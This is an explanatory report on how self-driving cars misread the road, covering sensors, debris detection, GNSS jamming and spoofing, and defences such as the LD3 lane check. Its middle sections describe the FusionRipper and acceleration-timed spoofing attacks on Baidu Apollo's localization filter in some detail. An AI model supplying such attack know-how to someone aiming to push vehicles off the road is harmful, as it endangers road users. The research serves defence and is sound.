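# How self-driving cars misread the road: satellite interference, debris, bad surfaces, failing sensors and deliberate attacks

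## How a self-driving car perceives the road and how it can be misled

A self-driving car steers, accelerates, brakes and signals based on an estimate, updated many times a second, of where it is and what surrounds it. The data for that estimate come from cameras, radar, satellite receivers and, on many robotaxis, lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Fog, a dirty lens or an unusual piece of debris can make the estimate wrong, as can an attacker with a sticker, a laser or a radio transmitter.

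Driverless cars are now ordinary traffic in parts of the United States. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, served 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). A UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems in June 2026, which require them to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Countries have six months to object to a draft regulation on approving the vehicles, which the Secretary-General received on July 28 (United Nations, 2026).

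### Who drives, and under what conditions

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task with no human ready to take over, as in a robotaxi. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it throughout. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale of six levels, from 0 to 5. Driver assistance of this kind is Level 2, and robotaxis are Level 4. Level 3 is harder to classify because the system drives but a human must take over on request. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, still counts it as an ADS.

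The level of automation describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels. The level also depends on the role the design assigns to the human, regardless of what the human does, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Emergency braking does not count as automation because it acts only for a moment.

According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can do all the driving to a chosen destination, but it still counts as driver assistance (Level 2) because the driver has to watch and be ready to intervene. If it overlooks an obstacle, the driver may still brake, whereas a robotaxi has no driver to do so. The crash reporting rules also differ. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report crashes involving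 automated driving systems (ADS) if they cause enough property damage, but Level 2 crashes only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. So if a driver-assistance car hits debris and wrecks its bumper, the crash may not appear in the federal data.

Each ADS also has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which its developer designed it to work properly. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California, covers all road types, speed limits and hours, as well as rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice widely covers the roadway. A car that meets conditions outside its limits must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", normally a safe stop. But the car first has to detect those conditions, and software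 that mistakes ice for wet asphalt will keep driving. Developers can't avoid debris by restricting the domain, since a box can fall onto any road.

### A box in the lane

Suppose a wooden box 30 centimetres high has fallen off a truck and lies 90 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs v²/2a, or 75 metres, to stop, and half a second of computing and brake delay would add another 15. Together these take up the full 90 metres, so the software has to identify the box correctly almost immediately.

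Sunlight bounces off the box into the cameras, and a lidar pulse travels to the box and back in 0.6 millionths of a second. Half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. A neural network then searches the data for objects. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on perception, describes the output for a camera image as a list of objects, each with an outline, a class label and a confidence score. Finding the outline is called detection, and choosing the label is called classification. The label usually comes from a fixed list of classes, which may well have no entry for a wooden box.

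Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next to calculate the box's speed, which is zero. Meanwhile, localization estimates the car's own position and heading, which shows which lane the car is in, and so which lane the box is in. Prediction extends every object's path a few seconds ahead. The box will stay put, and the van in the next lane will probably keep coming. Planning compares the possible paths (brake, change lanes, pass over the box) and picks one. Control turns the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle.

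Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. Khan and colleagues call this a critical trust assumption, and it explains how a small error in perception can cause a collision or sudden braking on an empty road. If the box is missing from the list of detected objects, even a good planner won't slow the car for it.

### What each sensor contributes

Cameras provide most of the information needed to interpret a scene, such as the colour of a traffic light, the words on a sign, or that a brown patch is a box. They measure distance only indirectly. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of ways to combine sensors, reports that cameras perform poorly at night and in direct sun. Waymo (2026), describing its sixth-generation sensors, also lists raindrops, road grime and ice as problems for cameras.

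Lidar measures shape and distance by day or night, with millimetre precision according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Bad weather and dark or mirror-like surfaces degrade it, and its measurements come in layers with gaps between them, according to *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving networks. The gaps matter for low debris because beams 0.2 degrees apart are 31 centimetres apart at 90 metres, so at most one row of points lands on the box.

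Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed from the echo. It works in rain, fog and dust, but its picture is coarse. How well it detects an object also depends on the material. Metal returns a strong echo, while wood, according to *AD²*, is almost transparent to radar.

Receivers for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, give an absolute position anywhere with a clear view of the sky. Atmospheric disturbances distort the signals, and tunnels and tall buildings block them.

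Motion sensors fill such gaps. Accelerometers, gyroscopes and wheel counters work in any weather and need no external signal, but their errors accumulate, as *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey of positioning methods, explains. The software integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a constant accelerometer error b becomes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute, so it needs regular correction from satellites or a map.

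A stored map records lanes, kerbs and signs in fine detail. The car can find its position by matching what its cameras and lidar detect against the map. Waymo treats the map as a "prior", an expectation that live data can overrule. The map doesn't show changes made since its last update or loose objects such as a box lying in the road.

Sensor fusion combines these sources into one estimate. Companies disagree about how many of them a car needs. Waymo holds that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless service at scale. Tesla launched a camera-only robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Nebot and Berrio Perez judge that both companies' cars performed well within their service areas there. Waymo has a commercial interest in its position, but cameras do fail in some glare and darkness. Even so, adding kinds of sensor can give less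 protection than their number suggests. For a wooden box at 90 metres, the radar contributes almost nothing and the lidar only a single row of points, so a car with all three kinds of sensor relies mainly on its cameras.

### Five kinds of error

A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that the system does not report, such as a box on the road, which the car can then hit. A ghost object, or false positive, is one that the system reports but that isn't there, which can make the car brake hard with traffic behind it. The software reports an object when its confidence score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, it detects more real objects but also reports more shadows and puffs of steam as obstacles, so designers cannot minimise both errors simply by adjusting the threshold.

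A wrong label can cause harm because the software uses it to predict how an object will move. If the software labels a box as a pedestrian, it allows for the box to start moving, which delays the car. Labeling a crouching person as a box is more dangerous because the software then predicts that the person won't move at all.

The car can also detect every object correctly but be wrong about its own position or heading. Its sensors locate objects relative to the car, so a heading error puts them in the wrong place on the map. An error of one degree moves an object 90 metres away sideways by about 1.6 metres, which may be enough to shift it from the lane to the shoulder.

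Finally, the system may detect an object correctly but misjudge its importance. It may make an emergency stop for an empty plastic bag, or fail to recognize a serious hazard. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with a clear lane beside it. If the car considered only geometry, it could drive past. Waymo adds a slower model, trained on images and language, whose output can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

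This sorting works best on software that keeps an explicit list of objects, and part of the industry is moving away from such software. In an end-to-end system, one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced its whole driving software with such a network in version 12, in 2024. They expect this approach to cope better with rare situations because engineers don't have to write a rule for each one. However, failures are harder to diagnose, because after an end-to-end car hits a box, there may be no object list showing whether the network missed the box or dismissed it. Waymo also trains its model end to end, but keeps objects and road layout as readable intermediate results, and a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it.

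### Accidents and attacks

Sensor data doesn't show why it is wrong. If the camera misses a box on the road, the planner receives a list of objects without the box, whether the cause was low sun or someone blinding the camera with a laser. Khan and colleagues sort the goals of 48 published attack studies under headings such as misclassification, missed detection and lane misdetection, and the same headings would suit a study of fog. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore put innocent and malicious causes into one scheme. Much of the engineering also overlaps, since cross-checking sensors can reveal both a failing part and a forged signal.

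Weather and debris occur by chance, so their danger depends on how often they coincide with a weak point in the car's perception. A flaw that appears in one scene out of ten million may cause very little harm. But an attacker can search for that scene and reproduce it at will, so a low average failure rate doesn't protect against attacks. Attacks can also undermine the protection that redundant sensors provide. If a camera and a lidar each miss an object once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million. Heavy rain makes the failures less independent because it impairs both sensors, and an attacker who targets both at once can remove the independence entirely.

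In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group opposed to cars, urged San Francisco residents to put traffic cones on the hoods of empty robotaxis. It wanted to sway a state vote on expanding the services of Waymo and Cruise, then a General Motors company. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reported that a car with a cone on its hood flashed its lights and stayed put until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that a technician had to come and reset the car. A reporter from the local news site Mission Local watched the protesters stop one car from each company within 45 minutes. Cruise told Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, that the effect on its fleet was small. The regulators approved the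 expansion in August by three votes to one.

The cone was real, so it was not a ghost. The software may have detected it correctly but treated it like a cone standing in the road. Stopping may also have been the right response, since with an unexplained object on the hood, possibly in front of a sensor, there was some reason to keep the car stopped. Neither company answered questions about why the trick worked. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told the US public radio network NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that developers make such software as conservative as possible, so it sometimes stays stopped when it could safely drive on. That is consistent with what happened with the cones, though Wan had studied open-source software, not the two companies' own.

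A cone on the hood produces the same sensor data whether a protester or a prankster puts it there. The protesters, however, did this repeatedly, at times and places they chose. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office alleges that in a later case, in July 2025, a man jumped onto the hood of a Waymo car and put a cone on its sensor dome.

Cars in the same two fleets were also failing to stop when they should have, with no protester involved. San Francisco's fire chief, whose complaint Taylor reported, had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, including cars that ran over fire hoses and drove into active fire scenes. KQED reported that others drove through yellow emergency tape. Making the cars more cautious in general might have stopped them at the tape, but it would also have made them easier to disable with cones.

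## Satellite positioning under interference and spoofing

Self-driving cars work out their position partly from radio signals sent by satellites some 20,000 kilometres away. These signals are very faint when they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them.

### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The receiver notes when a signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Three distances would fix its position if it had an atomic clock like the satellites. Its clock is much cheaper, and light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so even a tiny clock error spoils every distance. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite i it has the equation

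ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, x the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. Position has three coordinates, so four satellites are enough to solve for everything. With corrections from ground stations, a good receiver under open sky is accurate to centimetres.

Satellite positioning depends on when signals arrive, and tall buildings can delay them. If a signal reaches the antenna only after bouncing off a facade, and the detour adds 20 metres, the satellite seems 20 metres too far away and the computed position shifts. Google (2019) addressed this problem on phones by matching the camera image against stored images with known locations. Robotaxis can use map matching to correct their position in the same way.

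The receiver gets no signal in a tunnel. Jamming has the same effect, because radio noise drowns out the satellite signal. Unlike tunnels, which the map shows, jammers can be anywhere.

In spoofing, an attacker sends imitation satellite signals slightly stronger than the real ones, and the receiver locks onto them. The attacker shifts the timing of these signals to control the position the receiver computes. Albright, who works on detecting such signals at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, notes that a spoofed receiver can report normal progress while the vehicle is standing still or going the wrong way. Jamming is easier for the software to detect because the receiver stops giving positions.

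### Interference on the roads in 2025 and 2026

This interference has disrupted drivers' ordinary navigation apps in northern Poland. Auto Świat's 2026 article *Coraz częstsze problemy z GPS w Polsce. Specjaliści nie mają dobrych wieści* describes a drive from Kashubia to Warsaw on which the car's marker jumped off the road and into the fields. The writer assumed the phone had broken and at one point didn't know which way to turn. The problem is growing across Pomerania and appears regularly elsewhere in the country.

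The European Commission (2025) reported that a growing number of users, including airlines, were seeing positioning errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. It said these errors were common in the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. Combs reported in *No direction home* (December 2026) that navigation problems had surged.

In the United States the records mostly concern stolen freight. Thieves have taken more than $100 million of data center equipment since June 2026, according to news reports collected in *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. In one of the largest thefts, the thieves faked the tracking coordinates. A trucking association's 2026 report, quoted in RF Design's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Targets Trucking*, calls GPS spoofing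 a "prevalent technique" in cargo theft. These cases are weaker evidence about driving than they may appear, because the thieves wanted to mislead the people tracking the truck, and someone who has already broken into a company's accounts may be able to falsify coordinates without transmitting a fake satellite signal.

None of these records involves a driverless car that went off course, but that isn't very reassuring because monitoring is so limited. RNTF points out that the US has no wide-area system for detecting GPS interference, and that the one federal agency able to act against illegal transmissions has few resources to do so. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) is still planning research into how common spoofing is in trucking.

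### Combining satellites, motion sensors and a map

A self-driving car can easily reject a position error of hundreds of kilometres. An error of half a metre is harder to reject, and how the car handles it depends on how it combines its sources of position. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which weights each source by its uncertainty. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 18 papers on combined localization from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and found that 14 used a Kalman filter.

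The filter stores an estimate of the car's position and a variance P, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. It repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it uses the motion sensors to predict the car's current position x, and P grows a little because those sensors have errors. In the update step, it takes a new position z, with its own variance R, from the satellites or the map and compares z with x. The difference, z − x, is called the innovation.

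Before using the new position, the filter checks whether the innovation is believable. An honest innovation should have a variance of P + R, so the filter computes

χ² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

and typically rejects the reading if the result exceeds 3.841. This is the chi-squared gate. Honest readings with normally distributed errors exceed that value 5% of the time. If the reading passes, the filter moves its estimate by a fraction of the innovation called the gain:

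K = P / (P + R)

The estimate becomes x + K(z − x), and its variance falls to (1 − K)P. So the larger the variance of the filter's prediction, the further the estimate moves towards a new reading.

For sideways position alone, a prediction variance of 0.01 square metres and a satellite variance of 0.04 give a combined variance of 0.05. The gate then rejects satellite readings more than √(3.841 × 0.05), or about 0.44 metres, from the prediction, and the gain is 0.2. A spoofed jump of 3 metres gives a χ² of 180, so the filter rejects it. An offset of 0.4 metres gives 3.2 and passes, but it moves the estimate by only 0.08 metres. The calculation is the same whether the offset comes from a spoofing transmitter or a reflection off a glass facade.

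Matching lidar scans against the map then gives a second position, which corrects the estimate. In good conditions, the variance of this position might be 0.002. The filter's variance is now 0.008, so the gain is 0.8, and a correct lidar position reduces the 8-centimetre error to 1.6 centimetres. Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, takes five lidar positions for every satellite position. If we ignore the uncertainty that motion adds between updates, five correct lidar positions would reduce the error to about 4 millimetres. An attacker who shifts the satellite position only slightly therefore has to start almost from zero each time.

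This protection weakens when the lidar match is poor, for example in heavy rain or where the street has changed since the last mapping. If the lidar variance rises to 0.2, one correct lidar position removes only 3 millimetres of the 8-centimetre error. The filter's own variance also grows, which widens the gate and raises the gain at the same time:

| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
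| Prediction variance | 0.01 m² | 0.09 m² |
| Satellite variance | 0.04 m² | 0.04 m² |
| Largest offset that passes the gate | 0.44 m | 0.71 m |
| Gain | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Largest shift from one false reading | 0.09 m | 0.49 m |

Suppose the uncertain filter accepts a false offset of 0.7 metres. Its estimate moves 0.48 metres, and its variance drops to 0.028 because it treats the false reading as information. If the lidar match then recovers and gives the correct position with a variance of 0.002, the filter's gate accepts that position only if it is within 0.34 metres of the estimate. The correct position is 0.48 metres away, so the filter rejects it as an outlier, and from then on it follows the false signal and keeps rejecting the correct lidar positions.

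### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues found this failure in Apollo's filter, which Baidu had tested with a large fleet and which is normally accurate to about 5 centimetres. Baidu releases the filter only as compiled code, so they could not analyse its equations directly. Instead they divided a four-minute recording from a car in Sunnyvale, California, into ten-second windows and searched each one for the false satellite positions that would move the filter's estimate furthest. They calculated that a sideways error of about 0.9 metres takes a car off a local road and 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane.

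In 76% of the windows, even the most effective false positions produced an error of less than 0.9 metres. With synthetic data free of sensor noise, the largest error was under 8 centimetres. But in 14% of the windows of the real recording, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The researchers confirmed from the logs that the filter had begun to reject the lidar positions as outliers, which they call the take-over effect. It occurred mainly when the uncertainty of the filter or the lidar match was high because of ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching.

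An attacker outside the car can't observe those uncertainties, so FusionRipper, the attack that the team designed, relies on watching how the car moves. The attacker follows the car and feeds its receiver a small, constant position offset. Most of the time this has little effect. If the car starts to drift within its lane, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, so the attacker quickly increases the offset. The car drifts in the direction opposite to the offset because its controller steers to correct an error that doesn't exist.

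On the Sunnyvale recording, FusionRipper pushed the position estimate far enough for the car to leave the road in 98% of attempts that could last two minutes. The constant offset alone succeeded in 14% of attempts, the growing offset alone in 10%, and random offsets in 3.7%. Across this recording and five from a South Korean dataset, FusionRipper's success rate was at least 97% for leaving the road and 91% for entering the oncoming lane, and an attack took less than 35 seconds on average.

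These rates are for an attacker who has found the best settings for each recording. When the team chose the settings on four of the Korean recordings and tested them on the fifth, the averages fell to 84% and 81%. The Korean data also lacked a lidar map, so the researchers gave the filter the true position instead of a lidar match. They argue that this made the attack harder, which seems right, since the attack exploits poor lidar matches, among other conditions.

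Recorded data doesn't change when the car steers, so the team also ran Apollo's controller and adjusted the data to follow its commands. The success rates were 97% and 94%. In a simulator running the complete Apollo software, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Working perception did not prevent these collisions because Apollo used it to find obstacles and relied on localization for the car's position on the road.

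The researchers did not test a real car, because of the cost and the laws on transmitting false signals. They therefore assumed that the attacker already controlled the receiver's output and knew the moving target's position to within centimetres. When they tripled the expected errors in the spoofed signal, the success rates fell to 84% and 74%. Other researchers had already spoofed the receivers of Tesla cars, but those cars had only driver-assistance systems.

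### How acceleration changes the risk

Shen and colleagues looked for causes of the take-over effect and found no significant link to the motion sensors' readings. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues disputed this in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025). Acceleration affects the matrix that the filter uses to carry its estimate and uncertainty forward, so the same false offset can have a different effect depending on how the car is moving.

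They tested the idea on simulated data without sensor noise, using their own filter, which also used velocity measurements. The filter's gain on satellite position rose with acceleration. At 2 metres per second squared, a false offset moved the estimate about 16% further than expected, and the excess reached 31% in fast, sharp turns. Turning at a steady speed made almost no difference. When the researchers removed the velocity measurement, the excess was the same at every acceleration, so the result depends on the filter's design.

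Their attack starts when the car pulls away, accelerates out of a turn or cruises at speed, and it does not need a vehicle following behind. They compared it with FusionRipper on Apollo's filter, using recorded data and large errors in the spoofed signal. It succeeded in 82.0% of attempts to force the car off the road, compared with 59.5% for FusionRipper, and in 73.5% of attempts to force it into the oncoming lane, compared with 45.5%. The average time to leave the road fell from 20.2 to 16.6 seconds, and the times varied much less.

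FusionRipper's 59.5% is well below the 84% that its designers measured with tripled errors. Zhang and colleagues also modelled a delay in the attacker's reactions, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison supports the claim that timing matters, but the size of the advantage could easily change under other assumptions about the attacker.

This team used a real vehicle, a small research chassis running Apollo on a closed road at 1 to 4 metres per second. The car struck the kerb both on a straight stretch and in a turn. For legal reasons, the researchers inserted the false positions into the car's data instead of transmitting them, so this experiment also did not test the radio part of the attack. The chassis could not exceed 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h), so the findings about high speed come from recordings and simulation.

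### How much robotaxis depend on GPS

Both studies concern filters that give significant weight to satellite positions. Zhang and colleagues report that Apollo kept the same fusion module from version 2.0 to version 10.0, so the problem is not confined to one old release. A company's commercial fleet may run different software from the public version.

Waymo describes a system that relies heavily on maps. Before opening a new area, its staff drive the streets and build a lidar map, and Waymo (2020) says these maps help its cars navigate where GPS struggles, as in tunnels or between skyscrapers. AI Magazine (2025), a trade publication, makes the broader claim that the mapping "removes reliance on external data sources like GPS". A car that can drive through a tunnel without satellites may still use them on an open road, where its vulnerability to interference or spoofing would depend on how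 heavily it relies on them.

Shen and colleagues could not determine whether Waymo's or General Motors' cars were vulnerable, because neither company publishes its localization software. A car that ignored satellites would be immune to this attack, but it would have no direct source of absolute position when it failed to match its sensor data to the map. A likely compromise is to give satellite readings little weight and reject any that differ much from the car's estimated position, though this loses some accuracy where the map is out of date.

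### Making signals harder to forge

Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so receivers accept imitations. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, began offering such proof on July 24, 2025. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) adds a cryptographic code to the data each satellite broadcasts. The satellite computes the code with a secret key and releases the key only afterwards. Receivers then use the key to check the code, but by that time it is too late for a forger to use it.

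OSNMA's authentication code protects the satellite's orbit and clock data, but the receiver computes distance from the message's arrival time. An attacker who records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it with a delay can therefore make the receiver compute a false distance from a message with a valid code. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, acknowledges in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* that OSNMA makes spoofing much harder but does not prevent it, and does nothing against jamming.

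A second Galileo service is meant to authenticate the distance measurement too. Its operators are completing the qualification of the main components, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. The Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that they also plan to use OSNMA to authenticate GPS navigation data. GPS has no open authentication service of its own, although a US government advisory board has recommended one, according to RNTF's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025).

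A receiver with several antennas can check where signals come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so the delay between a signal's arrival at two antennas on the roof differs from satellite to satellite. If one transmitter imitates all the satellites, the delay is the same for every signal. This check requires no change to the satellites. However, Shen and colleagues caution that more advanced spoofers can get around existing detection methods.

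ORNL has built a portable spoofing detector that analyses the radio signals directly, without a GPS receiver. ORNL reports that the device works in a moving vehicle, even when only some of the signals are false or when false and real signals are equally strong. It outperformed commercial systems at a test event held by the Department of Homeland Security. ORNL's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the team is still working on making the device affordable.

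### Checking the lane and stopping safely

Spoofing can't move the paint on the road. In 2023 Shen, Luo and colleagues, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used this fact for a defence called LD3. A camera measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane. The software computes the same distance from the Kalman filter's position and the map, and takes the difference r between the two. It then keeps a running score:

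Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b)

The constant b allows for normal disagreement. Small differences let the score fall back to zero, but a lasting difference larger than b raises the score until it passes a threshold and triggers the alarm.

The researchers tested LD3 on 562 FusionRipper attacks applied to recordings from local roads and highways. It detected every attack with no false alarms, and did so when the car was on average less than half a metre off course. This result came from the best of a range of alarm settings they tried on the same recordings. They calculated what the lane camera would have measured by adding the car's drift to the camera's original output, rather than using new images from a drifting car.

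After LD3 detects an attack, the car still has to stop without knowing exactly where it is. When the car only braked, over 75% of the attacks on one highway recording still took it off the road as it slowed, even though LD3 had detected them. The full version combines the lane camera with the Kalman filter during the stop, and gives less weight to whichever has been showing the larger deviation from the lane centre. With this version, none of the 562 attacks took the car off the road. Four pushed it temporarily across a lane line, but it always stopped inside its lane.

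LD3 also worked on a real research vehicle in a parking lot, at 2 and 4 metres per second. The team inserted the position error directly into the software, and with LD3 running, the car stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre. Without LD3, someone had to press the emergency button to keep the car from hitting the kerb.

Some roads have no lane markings, but this may matter less than expected, because only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts in the original FusionRipper data reached their goal on a stretch without lane lines. A more serious limit is that an attacker could try to deceive the lane camera at the same time. Shen and colleagues consider this very hard to coordinate, since the known attacks on lane detection use patterns placed on the road in advance, and FusionRipper's attacker can't predict where the filter will become vulnerable. Their argument is weaker against the later attack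 by Zhang and colleagues, which acts when the car accelerates, because an attacker can easily predict that a car will accelerate away from a traffic light.

LD3 brakes at 4 metres per second squared. From 26 metres per second, the average speed on one of the highway recordings, the car takes about 85 metres and six and a half seconds to stop, and it stops in a live traffic lane. Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a car under attack may be unable to find the shoulder safely, even if it detects the attack perfectly. An attacker who can no longer steer the car off the road could still use a false signal to strand it on a highway.

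## Detecting debris and other objects the system was not trained on

Even when a car has located itself exactly in its lane, it still has to detect whether the lane ahead is empty. Perception software detects cars and people well because its training data contain many examples of them. A ladder that has fallen off a van is harder to detect because the data may include no ladders.

### Why a ladder gets a familiar label

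Most published perception models are closed-set, which means that their fixed list of classes has no option for "none of these". SemanticKITTI, a lidar dataset that many researchers train on, has 19 classes, including car, person, road, building and vegetation. For each laser point, the network computes one number per class, the logit z_c. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

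p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

These probabilities always add up to 1, so the network has to divide the full probability among the 19 classes even if the ladder resembles nothing in the training data. The software then picks the class with the largest share.

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, put a chair on a road, and their lidar network labelled it "other vehicle" with high certainty. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show an armchair that a closed-set network labelled as road. The second mistake is more dangerous because a car will avoid a vehicle but drive into an object it has labelled as road.

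Developers can add ladders to the list of objects a system is trained to recognize, but they can't list everything that might fall off a truck. Datasets usually put rare items into a class such as "other object", which benchmarks leave out of the scoring. An alternative is open-set recognition, in which a model labels objects from the known classes and assigns everything else to one extra class, "unknown".

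Some obstacles belong to classes the system was trained on. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 78 datasets, gives the example of a fallen tree, which belongs to a known class, vegetation, and is dangerous only because it lies across the road. A model can label the tree correctly, but the car still has to work out that it is blocking the lane.

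### How far ahead the car must detect an object

A car at 65 mph needs about 99 metres to stop if the brakes act after one second and slow it at 6 metres per second squared, the same rate as in the wooden box example.

An object 15 centimetres high at 100 metres spans about 0.09 degrees, so a lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart would land roughly one row of points on it. Many sensors are coarser, including the lidar model used in the two newest benchmarks in this section. It spreads 128 beams over 45 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 0.35 degrees apart, or 62 centimetres at that distance, and the object falls between two beams about three times out of four. A camera with a focal length of 2,300 pixels does a little better, with an image of the object about 3.5 pixels tall.

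The 99 metres cover only an emergency stop. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset from a lidar maker, puts the required distance at 400 metres for 60 mph, or about 15 seconds of driving. The company has an interest in a high figure, and an emergency stop from 60 mph takes only about 87 metres under the assumptions above. But a car that detects debris earlier can change lanes or brake gently.

Most published research works at much shorter distances. *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a racing dataset, reports that the best 3D detectors generally aim for accuracy within 50 to 80 metres, although modern lidar can return points from 500 metres. A car that first detects an object at 50 metres can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 43 mph or less. *TruckDrive* (2026) reports that detectors using only 8-megapixel camera images can find objects at kilometre ranges, but these detectors look for classes they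 were trained on.

### Looking for obstacles without naming them

To avoid a ladder, the car only needs to know that something solid is there. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and stores the probability p that each cell contains something. A laser return from a cell raises p, and a beam that passes through the cell lowers it. The software stores the log-odds L, so that it can simply add up the evidence:

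L = ln(p / (1 − p))

L_new = L_old + ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the probability of occupancy given the latest measurement alone. Suppose a cell starts at p = 0.5 and each return has q = 0.7. One return raises p to 0.7, and three raise it to 0.93. The calculation is the same for a ladder as for a car, but it requires laser returns, and a 15-centimetre object at 100 metres may produce none.

The road reflects laser light too, so the software has to separate the road surface from whatever lies on it. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of sensors for railway crossings, describes a common method in which the software keeps the points above the road surface and groups neighbouring ones into clusters, each of which may be an obstacle. This method assumes that the ground is nearly flat. At 100 metres, an error of 0.1 degrees in the estimated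 slope shifts the road surface by 17 centimetres, more than the height of the object. When Nekrasov and colleagues tried a ground-removal program on their recordings, it worked near the car, but further away and on uneven roads it reported many obstacles that weren't there or treated real ones as ground.

Stereo cameras offer another way to find obstacles of any kind. Two cameras side by side see a point at distance Z in slightly different places, and the shift between the two images, the disparity, is

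d = f·B / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the cameras. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, built a detector at the carmaker Daimler with f = 2,300 and B = 0.21 metres, which gives a disparity of 24 pixels at 20 metres and 4.8 at 100.

Their method needs no model of the whole road. For each small patch of the image, it compares two hypotheses: the patch shows a roughly horizontal surface (free space), or it shows a roughly upright one (an obstacle). For each hypothesis, the software finds the plane that best maps the left image onto the right. It reports an obstacle if the images I are sufficiently more likely under the second hypothesis:

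ln P(I | obstacle) − ln P(I | free space) > ln γ

The threshold γ sets the usual balance between missed objects and ghosts.

To test the detector, the team recorded a dataset, also called Lost and Found, which was the first public one devoted mainly to lost cargo. It has 112 stereo video sequences with 2,104 annotated frames and 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet, a football and a toy car. The detector found objects as low as 5 centimetres from 20 metres away with few false alarms. A competing method that relied on an estimate of the road's shape did much worse on the test roads, which were more uneven than the training roads. None of the methods found a low piece of square timber in one scene.

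A car that detects an object at 20 metres can stop in time from about 24 mph. Larger objects further away can be harder to detect than the small ones in this result. If the cameras are 1.2 metres above the road, the disparity between the two camera images differs by 1 pixel between the top of a 5-centimetre object at 20 metres and the road visible behind it. For the 15-centimetre object at 100 metres, the difference is only 0.6 pixels, and the object covers fewer rows of the image.

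### Scoring how unfamiliar a point is

Researchers can also keep the closed-set network and compute an anomaly score from its output. A higher score means a point or pixel looks less like the known classes, and the software flags everything above a threshold as unknown. The table applies four common scores to invented logits for the classes vehicle, road and person.

| Score | Formula | Car: logits 9, 2, 1 | Ladder A: logits 3, −4, −5 | Ladder B: logits 3, 2.5, 2 |
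|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 1 − max p_c | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| Maximum logit | −max z_c | −9 | −3 | −3 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_c ln p_c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z_c) | −9.0 | −3.0 | −3.7 |

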